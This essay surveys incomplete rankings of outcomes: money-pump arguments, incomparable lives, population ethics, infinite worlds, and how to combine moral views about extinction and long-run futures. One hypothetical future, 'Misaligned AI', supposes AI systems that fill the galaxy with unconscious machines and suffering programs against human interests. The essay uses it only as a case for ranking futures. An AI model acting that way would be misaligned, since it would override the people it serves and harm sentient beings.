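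Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between law minus $2 and music. These are also incomparable, so the person might accept. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with law minus $2 and can't lead to anything they prefer to law minus $1, so a cautious person accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for a job they already had.

The argument needs many assumptions. The most disputed is that a choice should depend only on the options that remain, not on how the person arrived at them. The EA Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump conclusions shouldn't be treated as theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions, and that one assumption behind the pump for completeness is probably false.

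Someone can avoid Gustafsson's pump by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already given up. If they follow this rule, they will refuse offer 4 because they turned down music without the fee at offer 3. They will also refuse offer 2 because they turned down law minus $1 at offer 1. They can safely refuse offer 1, since they will end up with either law or music and won't have paid anything. In the simpler pump, someone who has traded $a^+$ for $b$ will refuse to trade $b$ for $a$. The rule doesn't require them, in either pump, to take something they like less than another option still on offer.

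Gustafsson replies that someone choosing between $a$ and $b$ can't get $a^+$ back, so having once had it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the choice. Looking back, they should regret the first trade, not the second. Oddly, the rule forbids someone who gave up $a^+$ to swap $b$ for $a$ but allows someone who started with $b$ to make the same swap.

Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Suppose someone is undecided between two complete rankings, which from best to worst are $b$, $a^+$, $a$ and $a^+$, $a$, $b$. The first supports trading $a^+$ for $b$, and the second supports trading $b$ for $a$, but neither supports making both trades. Gustafsson objects that a ban on the series is useless if no step is wrong, because the person can't use it to decide when to stop. Taking past refusals into account solves that problem by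 making the second trade wrong, but it gives up the assumption that only the remaining options matter.

This seems a minor drawback, since people often make plans and stick to them without thinking they have changed their minds about what is valuable. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also uses a puzzle about a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over a series of choices. Francis and Gustafsson themselves note that money-pump arguments against gaps in preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

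### How far the arguments reach

Even a successful money-pump argument would show only that a rational person needs complete preferences, which they could get by consistently applying a tie-breaking order. On Gustafsson's account, they would not need to have considered every pair of options, only to be disposed to rank any pair they did consider. A government that used such an order to rank a free future and an equal one would be safe from exploitation, but its decision would not make either future better than the other.

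The puzzle about the artist and the banker is a more direct threat because Negative Dominance and Personal Good are about betterness itself. But it shows only that those principles and the background assumptions can't all be true if the ranking has gaps. Someone more confident that the two lives are incomparable than that Negative Dominance is true can reject the principle instead. It would also be strange if rules for comparing lotteries settled whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, since the value of a lottery presumably depends on the value of its outcomes.

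Moreover, the two principles can conflict even when there are no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues imagine a lottery with endlessly many possible outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first has probability 1/3, and each later one is two thirds as likely as the one before. Outcome $n$ contains $2^{n-1}$ people who don't exist in any earlier outcome and have wellbeing of −1. It also contains everyone from the earlier outcomes, each with wellbeing of +1. The total is

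$$(2^{n-1} - 1) - 2^{n-1} = -1$$

The first lottery is certain to produce negative total wellbeing, yet each person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist. A second lottery reverses all the signs, so its total is certain to be +1, but each person has only a one-third chance of a good life if they exist. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. If total wellbeing determines which outcomes are better, Negative Dominance implies that the first lottery is not better, even though totals make all these outcomes comparable.

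If total wellbeing is what matters, at least one of the principles therefore fails in some infinite cases, and many other theories of value lead to the same conflict. Both principles could still hold whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite, and the argument against gaps requires only that. But once one exception is allowed, a believer in gaps can more easily defend another. The weaker version of Negative Dominance doesn't remove the conflict, so adopting it isn't enough to save Personal Good in every case.

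The arguments therefore don't establish that betterness is complete, but they do make gaps harder to defend for people who think incomparability is real than for people who think it is vagueness. Someone with Broome's view can evaluate the two treaties at each acceptable weight, choose the one that scores 6.6, and keep the weaker version of Negative Dominance. Someone with Raz's view can choose the same treaty, but needs another explanation of how it can be better when neither of its possible futures is.

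## Futures with different or infinite populations

In most of the examples so far, the same people existed in every option. Two long-run futures may have nobody in common after the first few generations, because couples who meet or conceive at a different time have different children. The number of people can also differ enormously. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settles the stars could support at least $10^{32}$ human lives of a century each, or $10^{52}$ similar lives in computer simulations. If humanity dies out this century, none of those people will exist. To rank such futures, we need to know how much an extra life is worth, and some philosophers think there is often no answer.

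### People who might never exist

If existing were better for someone than never existing, then never existing would be worse for them. But if they never existed, there would be nobody for it to be worse for. John Broome holds that existence and non-existence are incomparable from a person's own point of view. On his view, the world as a whole might still be better with that person in it.

Tarsney and colleagues report that Ralf Bader goes further: he thinks that if two worlds are identical except that one contains an extra person, they are incomparable overall, whatever that person's life is like. This fits the common feeling that nobody has to create happy people for those people's sake. But it also means that adding someone who lives in constant agony doesn't make a world worse, which is much harder to believe. And it removes the most obvious reason to rank a flourishing civilisation above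 a painless extinction, which is that the civilisation would contain many good lives.

A natural suggestion is to ignore anyone who exists in only one of the two worlds, and to compare the worlds by how well off the people they share are. Larry Temkin showed in 1987 that such a rule can go in a circle with only three possible people. Here is an example of that kind:

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
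| World 1 | 1 | 2 | doesn't exist |
| World 2 | doesn't exist | 1 | 2 |
| World 3 | 2 | doesn't exist | 1 |

Worlds 1 and 2 share only Bob, who is better off in World 1. Worlds 2 and 3 share only Cat, who is better off in World 2. Worlds 3 and 1 share only Ann, who is better off in World 3. The rule therefore ranks World 1 above World 2, World 2 above World 3, and World 3 above World 1. Although a single person seems a weak basis for each comparison, *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) shows that "almost Pareto" versions of the rule still conflict with the very modest principle that a change that benefits everyone is an improvement.

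The puzzle about the artist and the banker also has a version with non-existence in place of the banker's life. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people will exist under one lottery, and whether both or neither will exist under another. Each person has an even chance of existing either way, but would have a slightly better life under the second lottery, so that lottery is better for each of them. But the second lottery produces two people or none, while the first always produces one, so on Bader's view neither outcome of the second is better than either outcome of the first. Someone who holds this view therefore has to reject one of the principles behind the puzzle.

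### A neutral range

A less sweeping view is that only some lives are neutral. Adding a wonderful life makes the world better and adding a terrible one makes it worse, but adding a life within some range of welfare in between does neither. Johan Gustafsson and Elliott Thornley have both defended the idea that some lives, perhaps those with a certain mixture of triumph and tragedy, are incomparable with non-existence in this way.

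If adding a life is neutral across a whole range of welfare levels, the worlds with and without that life must be incomparable rather than equally good. Suppose instead that adding a person at welfare 1 left the world exactly as good as before, and so did adding the same person at welfare 2. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, even though the second is better for that person and worse for nobody.

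We can model the range with critical-level utilitarianism, which Tarsney and Thomas define by the formula

$$V = N(\bar{w} - c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\bar{w}$ is their average welfare and $c$ is the critical level, the welfare above which an extra life improves the world. With a neutral range from 0 to 2, every critical level from 0 to 2 is acceptable, and one future counts as better than another only if it is better at all of them.

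Future A has 10 billion people at welfare 10, and Future B has $10^{20}$ people at welfare 1.

| Critical level | Value of Future A | Value of Future B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{11}$ | $10^{20}$ | B |
| 1 | $9 \times 10^{10}$ | 0 | A |
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{10}$ | $-10^{20}$ | A |

If we count all welfare above 0, B is better by a factor of a billion. If we count only welfare above 2, each life in B makes the world worse, and A is better. The two futures are therefore incomparable.

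If B lost $10^{15}$ units of welfare, 10,000 times as much as A contains, it would still rank above A at a critical level of 0, so it would still not be worse than A. B would become worse than A only if its average welfare fell below a billionth of a unit, and better only if its average rose to slightly above 2.

Broome calls this greedy neutrality, because adding neutral lives seems to cancel out bad things that happen alongside it. The problem is clearer when the bad things happen to people who exist anyway. Suppose we start with Future A, add $10^{20}$ people at welfare 1, and lower the original 10 billion people from 10 to −10. Adding people was supposed to be neutral, and making 10 billion people miserable is bad, so the two changes together should be bad. But at a critical level of 0, the added lives contribute $10^{20}$ units and the harm to the original people subtracts only $2 \times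 10^{11}$, so the result is not worse than A.

Broome prefers a single neutral level whose position is vague. Only lives exactly at that level are neutral, so the extra lives at welfare 1 count in favour of the future if the level is below 1 and against it if the level is above 1. It is still indefinite whether the extra lives make up for the misery of the original 10 billion.

### An impossibility theorem

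Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes how impossibility theorems in population ethics work. Someone lists principles that seem hard to deny, then finds a series of populations in which the principles require each to be better than the next, round in a circle. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several such theorems. One of them shows that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all of these conditions:

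- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and all of them are better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
- **Non-extreme priority:** there is some number of people for whom very high welfare, instead of very low positive welfare, is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person.
- **Non-elitism:** in a large enough group, it is at least as good for everyone to be at one level as for one person to be slightly above it and everyone else to be at some lower level.
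- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- **Weak quality addition:** for any population, there is a group with very high welfare that would be at least as good to add as some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius's theorem doesn't assume completeness, so giving up completeness alone doesn't avoid the theorem. But most of its conditions require one population to be "at least as good as" another, which means the two can't be incomparable. If we weaken "at least as good as" to "not worse than", the proof fails, because "not worse than" isn't transitive when some populations are incomparable.

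At a critical level of 0, enough lives at welfare 1 outweigh any group of very happy people, which violates weak quality addition. At a critical level of 2, adding $10^{20}$ people at welfare 1 has a value of $-10^{20}$, while adding 10 billion people at −10 has a value of $-1.2 \times 10^{11}$, so it would be better to add the miserable people. Arrhenius calls this result of a positive critical level the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 2, so that every critical level in it is acceptable, all five conditions hold in their weaker form. But adding the 10 billion miserable people is then *not worse* than adding the $10^{20}$ modestly happy ones. Many people who wanted to avoid the Strong Sadistic Conclusion will find that almost as bad.

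### Endless futures

The universe may also contain infinitely many people. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) points out that measurements of the curvature of space are consistent with an infinite universe, and that popular theories of the early universe predict infinitely many regions where life could arise. Even a future that is certain to end can have an infinite expected length. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction $h$, it lasts $1/h$ years on average. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) notes that the expected length is infinite if $h$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some ceiling.

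Adding up welfare no longer works in such cases. An endless series of generations at welfare 1 has an infinite total, and so does the same series at welfare 2, although the second is better for everyone. Economists and philosophers have therefore looked for rankings that satisfy two conditions directly:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first and none are worse off, then the first world is better.
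- **Finite anonymity:** if finitely many people swap welfare levels, the world stays exactly as good.

Together these principles rank many infinite worlds. For example, the series of generations 0, 3, 1, 1, … is better than 2, 0, 1, 1, …, where both continue with 1s forever, because swapping the first two numbers of the second series gives 0, 2, 1, 1, …, which is lower in the second generation and equal in every other. But the principles don't rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because turning one into the other takes infinitely many swaps.

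Anonymity can't extend to infinitely many swaps without contradicting Pareto. Suppose people are numbered, and in one world everyone with an even number is happy, while in another only multiples of four are. Each world has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so infinitely many swaps can turn one into the other, and extended anonymity would rank them equally. But Pareto ranks the first higher, because it is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for no one.

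### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. His proof takes the comparisons that follow from the two conditions and extends them to a complete ranking using a general theorem about orders. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many selections have been made without giving a rule for making them.

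In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), Zame showed that this reliance is unavoidable. Any such ranking gives rise to a non-measurable set, one to which the usual theory of length and volume can't assign a size. Mathematicians can consistently do without such sets if they replace the axiom of choice with a weaker one that is enough for nearly all of economics and classical analysis. So nobody can prove from those weaker axioms that the ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that a particular formula defines one. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result, showing that the ranking implies the existence of another kind of irregular set, a non-Ramsey set. According to *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), the ranking requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than either kind of set does.

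So a ranking of infinite worlds from worse to better could be complete, but if it also satisfied these two conditions, no one could state its rule. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, think such a ranking would be objectionably arbitrary, because it would involve infinitely many brute facts about which world is better, with no principle to explain them. They see this as a fairly strong argument for gaps in the ranking. Someone who believes that moral truths exist whether or not anyone can express them may find it less convincing.

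Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations alike must leave almost all pairs of infinite series without a strict order, so that neither is better. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) disproved this in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* by showing that there are complete rankings that satisfy both conditions and put almost every pair in strict order, although nobody can describe such a ranking. Zame had correctly shown that neither the pairs in which the first series is better nor the pairs in which the second is better contain a measurable collection of positive size, but two such irregular collections can together include almost everything. In a correction submitted to the journal that published Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen confirm that his other theorems stand.

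Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, ask when anonymity allows each infinite series to have a numerical score. They use a weaker form of Pareto that applies only when all but finitely many generations gain and none lose. A suitable score exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which extend without end in both directions. A scale of 0, 1, 2 and so on meets this condition, but a continuous scale, even one from 0 to 1, does not, because it contains such a subset. Where the score exists, it must sometimes ignore a gain to a single generation.

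### Clement and Stormy

Finite anonymity is a weak form of impartiality, since it permits rankings that depend on the order in which people live. Askell uses two imaginary worlds, Clement and Stormy, to argue that a fuller impartiality leads to gaps almost everywhere in the ranking. Each world is an endless sea with infinitely many islands, and four people live on each island. In Clement, three people on each island are happy and one is miserable. In Stormy, one is happy and three are miserable. The two worlds have no people in common.

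Clement seems clearly better. But suppose we accept Pareto, transitivity, and that who the people are makes no difference to the comparison. Then if different people fill the places in both worlds and everything else stays the same, the new pair must compare the same way as the old one.

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy, and let the two groups of people trade places. Stormy's people move to a copy of Clement, with three happy places on each island. The people who were happy on Stormy's odd-numbered islands take all of those places, which they can fill because they are infinite in number. Everyone else gets a miserable place. Nobody is better off than in Stormy, and those who were happy on even-numbered islands are worse off, so Stormy is better than this copy of Clement.

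Clement's people move to a copy of Stormy, with one happy place on each island. There are infinitely many happy places, enough for everyone who was happy in Clement and half of those who were miserable. Some people gain and nobody loses, so this copy of Stormy is better than Clement. If a prime marks a copy, we now have

$$\text{Clement} \succeq \text{Stormy} \succ \text{Clement}' \succeq \text{Stormy}' \succ \text{Clement}$$

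which makes Clement better than itself. The assumption must therefore be false. A different allocation of places rules out Stormy's being at least as good as Clement, so the two worlds are incomparable.

The argument assumes that anyone could occupy any place. Some philosophers deny this because they think certain facts about a person, such as their parentage, are essential to being that person. Askell replies that the swaps need only be logically possible, and that it would be strange if two worlds were comparable only because of facts about ancestry.

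Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, show how far the gaps extend when both worlds contain the same people. They combine Pareto with the requirement that relabelling everyone in both worlds must not change the comparison, and add a condition on mixtures of worlds that rules out giving weight to equality as such. When each world has only finitely many different welfare levels, the most complete ranking that satisfies all three conditions compares worlds by adding up everyone's gains and losses, provided the result doesn't depend on the order of addition. If infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, the result does depend on the order, and the worlds are incomparable under any ranking that meets the conditions.

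### Counting only what we can change

Perhaps none of this matters in practice, because humans can affect only a finite part of the universe. If an action costs one person 1 unit of welfare, gives two others 1 unit each and leaves infinitely many people untouched, the differences add up to

$$-1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + \dots = 1$$

and the action makes the world better. Tarsney and Wilkinson show that almost every proposal for infinite worlds agrees with this method. They extend it to risky choices, where we can ignore anyone whose chances are the same under both options. Physics gives some support to the idea that we can ignore almost everyone, since nothing travels faster than light and the universe seems to be heading for a state in which life as we know it is impossible. Random fluctuations might create new minds after that, and our actions might even affect which ones appear, but nobody can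 predict how.

The reply is weakest for the choices that matter most to the long run. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider it speculative but not impossible that a surviving civilisation could learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive could therefore slightly change the prospects of infinitely many people. Some such changes are easy to judge, for example if everyone affected would have a good life, but others are not. Suppose a decision slightly raises the chance that an infinite society will alternate between people at welfare 2 and 6, instead of 3 and 4. Half of them would lose and half would gain, so the sum of the differences again depends on the order of addition.

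Even when we can compare infinite effects, theories in the spirit of total utilitarianism imply that any chance of an infinite improvement, however small, outweighs any finite good. Speculation about new universes could then override every other consideration.

### Using the order of space and time

Other theories compare infinite worlds by how people are arranged in them. For an endless series of generations, the overtaking criterion ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Ord's method goes further and gives each series an infinite number as its value. If a constant welfare of 1 is worth $\omega$, a constant welfare of 2 is worth $2\omega$, and the series 0, 1, 1, 1, … is worth $\omega - 1$. These values can therefore reflect both infinite differences and the loss of a single unit of welfare.

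Some series still have no definite place in the ranking. The running total of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … goes 1, −1, 2, −2, … and never stays above or below zero. Ord's method makes the value positive if we use the totals at odd-numbered dates, and negative if we use those at even-numbered dates. We can fill every such gap by choosing an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which infinite sets of dates count. But no finite description picks out a particular ultrafilter, so Ord accepts that the ranking will be either incomplete or arbitrary.

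Expansionism compares worlds that extend through space by the welfare inside a region that grows steadily until it includes everything. Every large enough region of Clement contains more happiness than the matching region of Stormy, so Clement is better, as most people would expect. But expansionism conflicts with Pareto. In the copy of Stormy that contains Clement's people, some of them are better off than in Clement and none are worse off. Yet each island in the copy has only one happy person, so expansionism ranks the copy below Clement. Askell thinks we should favor Pareto over expansionism. Anyone who favors expansionism has to accept that a change can make the world worse even if it harms nobody and helps infinitely many people.

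Ord's method has a related difficulty in space, because it needs a central point to start adding from, and the universe doesn't seem to have one. Another option is to give welfare less weight the further away it is in time. But in an infinite universe we would also have to discount for distance in space, and we could then improve the world just by moving happy people closer to us.

### Living with the gaps

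Goodman and Lederman think it is at least an open question whether completeness fails for infinite worlds. If it does, we can keep Pareto and a strong form of impartiality. How much this matters in practice depends on how often we have to choose between incomparable options. If our actions have predictable effects on only finitely many people, the sum of differences ranks them as well as it would in a finite world. If many of our actions slightly help infinitely many people and slightly harm infinitely many others, most of our options could turn out to be incomparable. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope this isn't the case, but think that if it is, we have a good reason to give up the total view that implies it.

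Askell finds that widespread gaps in the ranking create serious puzzles about which actions are permissible, both for people who believe in duties and rights and for those who judge actions only by their results. Many people think it would be wrong to bring about Stormy when one could have brought about Clement. If the two are incomparable, the reason can't be that Stormy is worse.

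## Where moral views disagree about the order

A ranking of futures can be incomplete even if everyone accepts the same theory of what makes a future good. But people accept different theories, and two theories can each rank every future while one ranks extinction worst and the other ranks it best.

### Four views of four futures

People may disagree about the order because they value different things or because they expect different things to happen. To separate the two, suppose everyone agrees on what these four futures would be like:

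- **Extinction:** a disaster kills every creature on Earth in minutes, and the galaxy stays empty.
- **Misaligned AI:** AI systems leave the people alive today in peace on Earth. They fill the rest of the galaxy with unconscious machines and some programs that suffer.
- **Competition:** a war kills half of the people alive today. The surviving powers fill the galaxy with digital people, most of whom have good lives, but a few rulers torment theirs.
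- **Negotiated future:** everyone alive today survives, and the galaxy fills with people who have good lives and hardly ever suffer.

Total utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, while others give suffering priority. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. In the strongest form of this view, no amount of happiness makes up for someone else's suffering.

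A third view counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* includes John Broome's example of a couple who stay childless because they expect to be happier that way. Many people think the possible child's happiness gave the couple no reason to decide differently, which fits this view. A fourth view sets an upper limit on how good a future can be but no lower limit on how bad it can be.

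| View | Order, from best to worst | What depends on the theory | What depends on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Negotiated, competition, extinction, misaligned AI | The negotiated future is above extinction | All the other places |
| Priority to suffering | Extinction, negotiated, misaligned AI, competition | Nothing is above an empty galaxy | Whether extinction leaves the galaxy empty, and the order of the other three |
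| People who will exist anyway | Negotiated, misaligned AI, competition, extinction | The negotiated future is above extinction | The places of misaligned AI and competition |
| Ceiling but no floor | Negotiated, extinction, misaligned AI, competition | Any future with widespread torment is below extinction | Which futures contain torment, and how much |

Different facts would change these orders. For a total utilitarian, misaligned AI could move from last place to near the top if the machines were conscious and enjoyed their work. For someone who gives priority to reducing suffering, extinction could lose first place if wild animals went on suffering for millions of years, or if a cruel alien civilisation settled the galaxy instead.

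On the third view, misaligned AI would be no better than extinction if the AI killed everyone. Extinction might hardly matter if it happened because people gradually stopped having children.

### A ceiling on goodness

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses a "common-sense utopia" to explain why a ceiling on value is attractive. In this utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving this up for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, any future with more than 1,000 times as many would justify the gamble.

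Much smaller gambles raise the same problem. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted a written debate in which MacAskill compared a similar utopia with a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth

$$0.1 \times 20 = 2$$

utopias, so we should take it. MacAskill finds that hard to accept. With a ceiling just above the value of the first utopia, we should refuse.

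It is much harder to believe that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. Suppose the solar system is about to become a hell, and the only way to prevent this is a technology that might instead make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if it has more than a 90% chance of bringing a painless end. If the smaller hell were already almost as bad as a future can be, a tiny chance of a painless end would be enough to justify using it.

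Recall MacAskill and Assadi's point that, with a ceiling but no floor, even a tiny chance of hell across all $10^{22}$ reachable star systems makes survival bad in expectation. To see how tiny, suppose one happy star system is close to the ceiling, at a value of 1, and one hellish star system is worth −1. If $p$ is the chance that humanity's survival leads to hell in every star system, the expected value of survival is at most

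$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 10^{22}$$

This is negative when $p$ is more than about one in $10^{22}$, which is the chance of picking one particular star at random from all those within reach. Nobody could be confident that the risk is smaller than that. The negotiated future comes first on this view only because it is defined to exclude widespread torment. A real treaty would have some chance of going wrong, so it would rank below extinction.

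Someone could accept this ranking and still refuse to promote extinction, because moral rules against killing and lying don't depend on which future is best. But many people would rather reject the assumption that there is an upper limit on how good a future can be.

The ceiling also makes the value of human survival depend on strangers. Suppose the value of a universe with $n$ happy star systems is

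$$V = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. If the universe is otherwise empty, one happy human system adds 0.5. If aliens already have 99 happy systems, it adds only about 0.0001. Humanity's survival would be about 5,000 times less important because of creatures we may never meet, or who died out long ago.

A large alien population would also make the ceiling nearly irrelevant to comparisons between good futures. With 99 happy alien systems, two human systems add almost exactly twice as much value as one, as they would without a ceiling. So the view no longer implies that we should refuse MacAskill's gamble, though it still gives losses much more weight than gains.

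It is also unclear where a ceiling would come from. In the symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John thought that a limit of, say, a trillion people would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". David Manheim suggested that a ceiling could arise less arbitrarily, because lives very similar to existing ones might add little. Lukas Gloor explained the modest utopia's appeal without invoking a ceiling, saying that it lets people who already exist carry on with their lives. If that is why we refuse the gamble, our refusal supports giving extra weight to existing people.

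### Combining the views

Most people who think about these questions aren't certain of any one view. A cautious way to combine several views is unanimity, which ranks one future above another only if every view does. Four futures make six pairs, and the four views in the table agree on only two of them. All four rank the negotiated future above both misaligned AI and competition, and these comparisons matter most to Karnofsky's case for caution. Unanimity leaves the other four pairs unranked, including misaligned AI and competition.

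Majority rule fills gaps but can go in a circle. Suppose we give three of the views one vote each on the remaining futures:

| View | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Competition | Extinction | Misaligned AI |
| Priority to suffering | Extinction | Misaligned AI | Competition |
| People who will exist anyway | Misaligned AI | Competition | Extinction |

Competition beats extinction by two votes to one, extinction beats misaligned AI by two to one, and misaligned AI beats competition by two to one. Writing $C$, $E$ and $M$ for the three futures, we get

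$$C \succ E \succ M \succ C$$

even though none of the three views is circular.

We could weight the votes by how likely we think each view is to be correct. The circle remains unless one view has at least half the weight, and a view with more than half decides every vote by itself.

Adding the view with a ceiling breaks the circle, because competition and extinction then tie at two votes each and extinction is unbeaten. But the circle comes back if we split total utilitarianism into two versions, one about pleasure and one about satisfied desires, and give each a vote. Majority rule doesn't determine how many votes a family of similar views should have.

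A third method uses the size of the differences as well as the order. If we have credence $c_i$ in view $i$, and that view gives future $x$ a value of $V_i(x)$, the combined value is

$$V(x) = c_1V_1(x) + c_2V_2(x) + \dots + c_nV_n(x)$$

Comparing value across moral views requires a common scale. A total utilitarian's unit is some amount of wellbeing, and there is no obvious way to convert it into the units of a view that puts a ceiling on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several methods, including giving all views the same distance between the best outcome and zero, between the worst and zero, or between the best and the worst. Another method gives every view the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and even about whether such comparisons mean anything.

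The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose survival has a 99% chance of leading to a utopia across all $10^{22}$ star systems, which is the best outcome, and a 1% chance of leading to an equally large hell. Extinction is worth 0. We give 50% credence to total utilitarianism, on which the hell is exactly as bad as the utopia is good, and 50% to the view with a ceiling, on which the hell is $10^{22}$ times as bad as the utopia is good.

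| What the views must agree on | Value of survival to a total utilitarian | Value of survival with a ceiling | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from zero to the best outcome | 0.98 | $-10^{20}$ | $-5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Distance from zero to the worst outcome | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.485 |
| Distance from the worst outcome to the best | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

Extinction is better on the scale in the top row, and would be even if our credence in the ceiling were only one in a billion billion. Survival is clearly better on the other two scales. Someone who combines views in this way therefore needs a reason for their choice of scale beyond liking the result.

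### Compromise valuations and moral trade

Karnofsky hopes that "compromise valuations" could let people cooperate without first settling which view is right. In *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to his call for research, he doubts that most people who claim to be fully committed to one ethical system would still endorse that after reflection. He suggests writing down a simple answer, such as "maximise the odds of utopia", finding the objections that its supporters take most seriously, proposing something better, and repeating the process. He thinks success could build enough trust to matter as much as large amounts of new money and talent.

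One way to reach such a compromise is moral trade, in which people with different moral views each do something the other values. Suppose a total utilitarian campaigns for space settlement while someone who gives priority to reducing suffering campaigns against it. Each campaign is worth 10 to the person who runs it and −10 to the other, so the total for each person is 0. If both instead spent their money on keeping cruel people out of power, each contribution might be worth 6 to the total utilitarian and 9 to the other person. Their totals would then rise to 12 and 18, respectively.

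But each could gain even more by going back to campaigning while the other kept the bargain. The total utilitarian would get 16 by doing so, and the other person would get 19. So they need to trust each other or check what the other is doing. Karnofsky also mentions acausal trade, a speculative form of cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices.

A user quoted in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* would like someone to build an AI system that finds such bargains for whole groups and gives each group as much as possible of what it cares about most. This might work well when people care about different things, but it works less well when they want the same resources for different purposes, since giving one group 5% more of the universe leaves 5% less for the others.

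Even a perfect bargain between the two campaigners wouldn't settle how to rank the futures. They could work together for decades and still disagree about whether extinction would be worse than a galaxy with some torment in it.

### How people rank these outcomes

Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second step, from near-extinction to extinction, was much worse than the first, but expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Participants first ranked the outcomes, and 83% of the British participants given the plain question ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those who gave this ranking then chose which difference was bigger. The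 table shows how many of them chose the step from 80% to 100%.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
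| Survival leads to a very long utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. Most answers to the plain question fit a concern for people who already exist, since four times as many of them die in the first step as in the second. When a utopia was at stake, most answers fit total utilitarianism better.

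Schubert and colleagues think people often overlook the long-term consequences of extinction until something draws attention to them. In the British and US samples, participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But reminding participants of the long-term consequences may have hinted at the expected answer as well as correcting an oversight.

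Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad at all. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people about extinction within the next 100 years:

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 143 people in China, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

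On average, the 2024 group ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight issues for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain this ranking well. But the median American in the 2022 sample thought the chance would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value made no difference to how highly people prioritised preventing extinction.

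Similarly, 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in mid-2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Other surveys suggest that many people give suffering priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a 2017 survey that asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. About a third ranked minimising suffering highest, more than for any other aim. In a survey of 99 people by Brian Tomasik, about 45% would not accept a minute of extreme suffering, however many extra happy years they got in return. The centre campaigns for this priority, and the second sample is small. People who want a civilisation to minimise suffering may also still prefer that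 civilisation to an empty galaxy.

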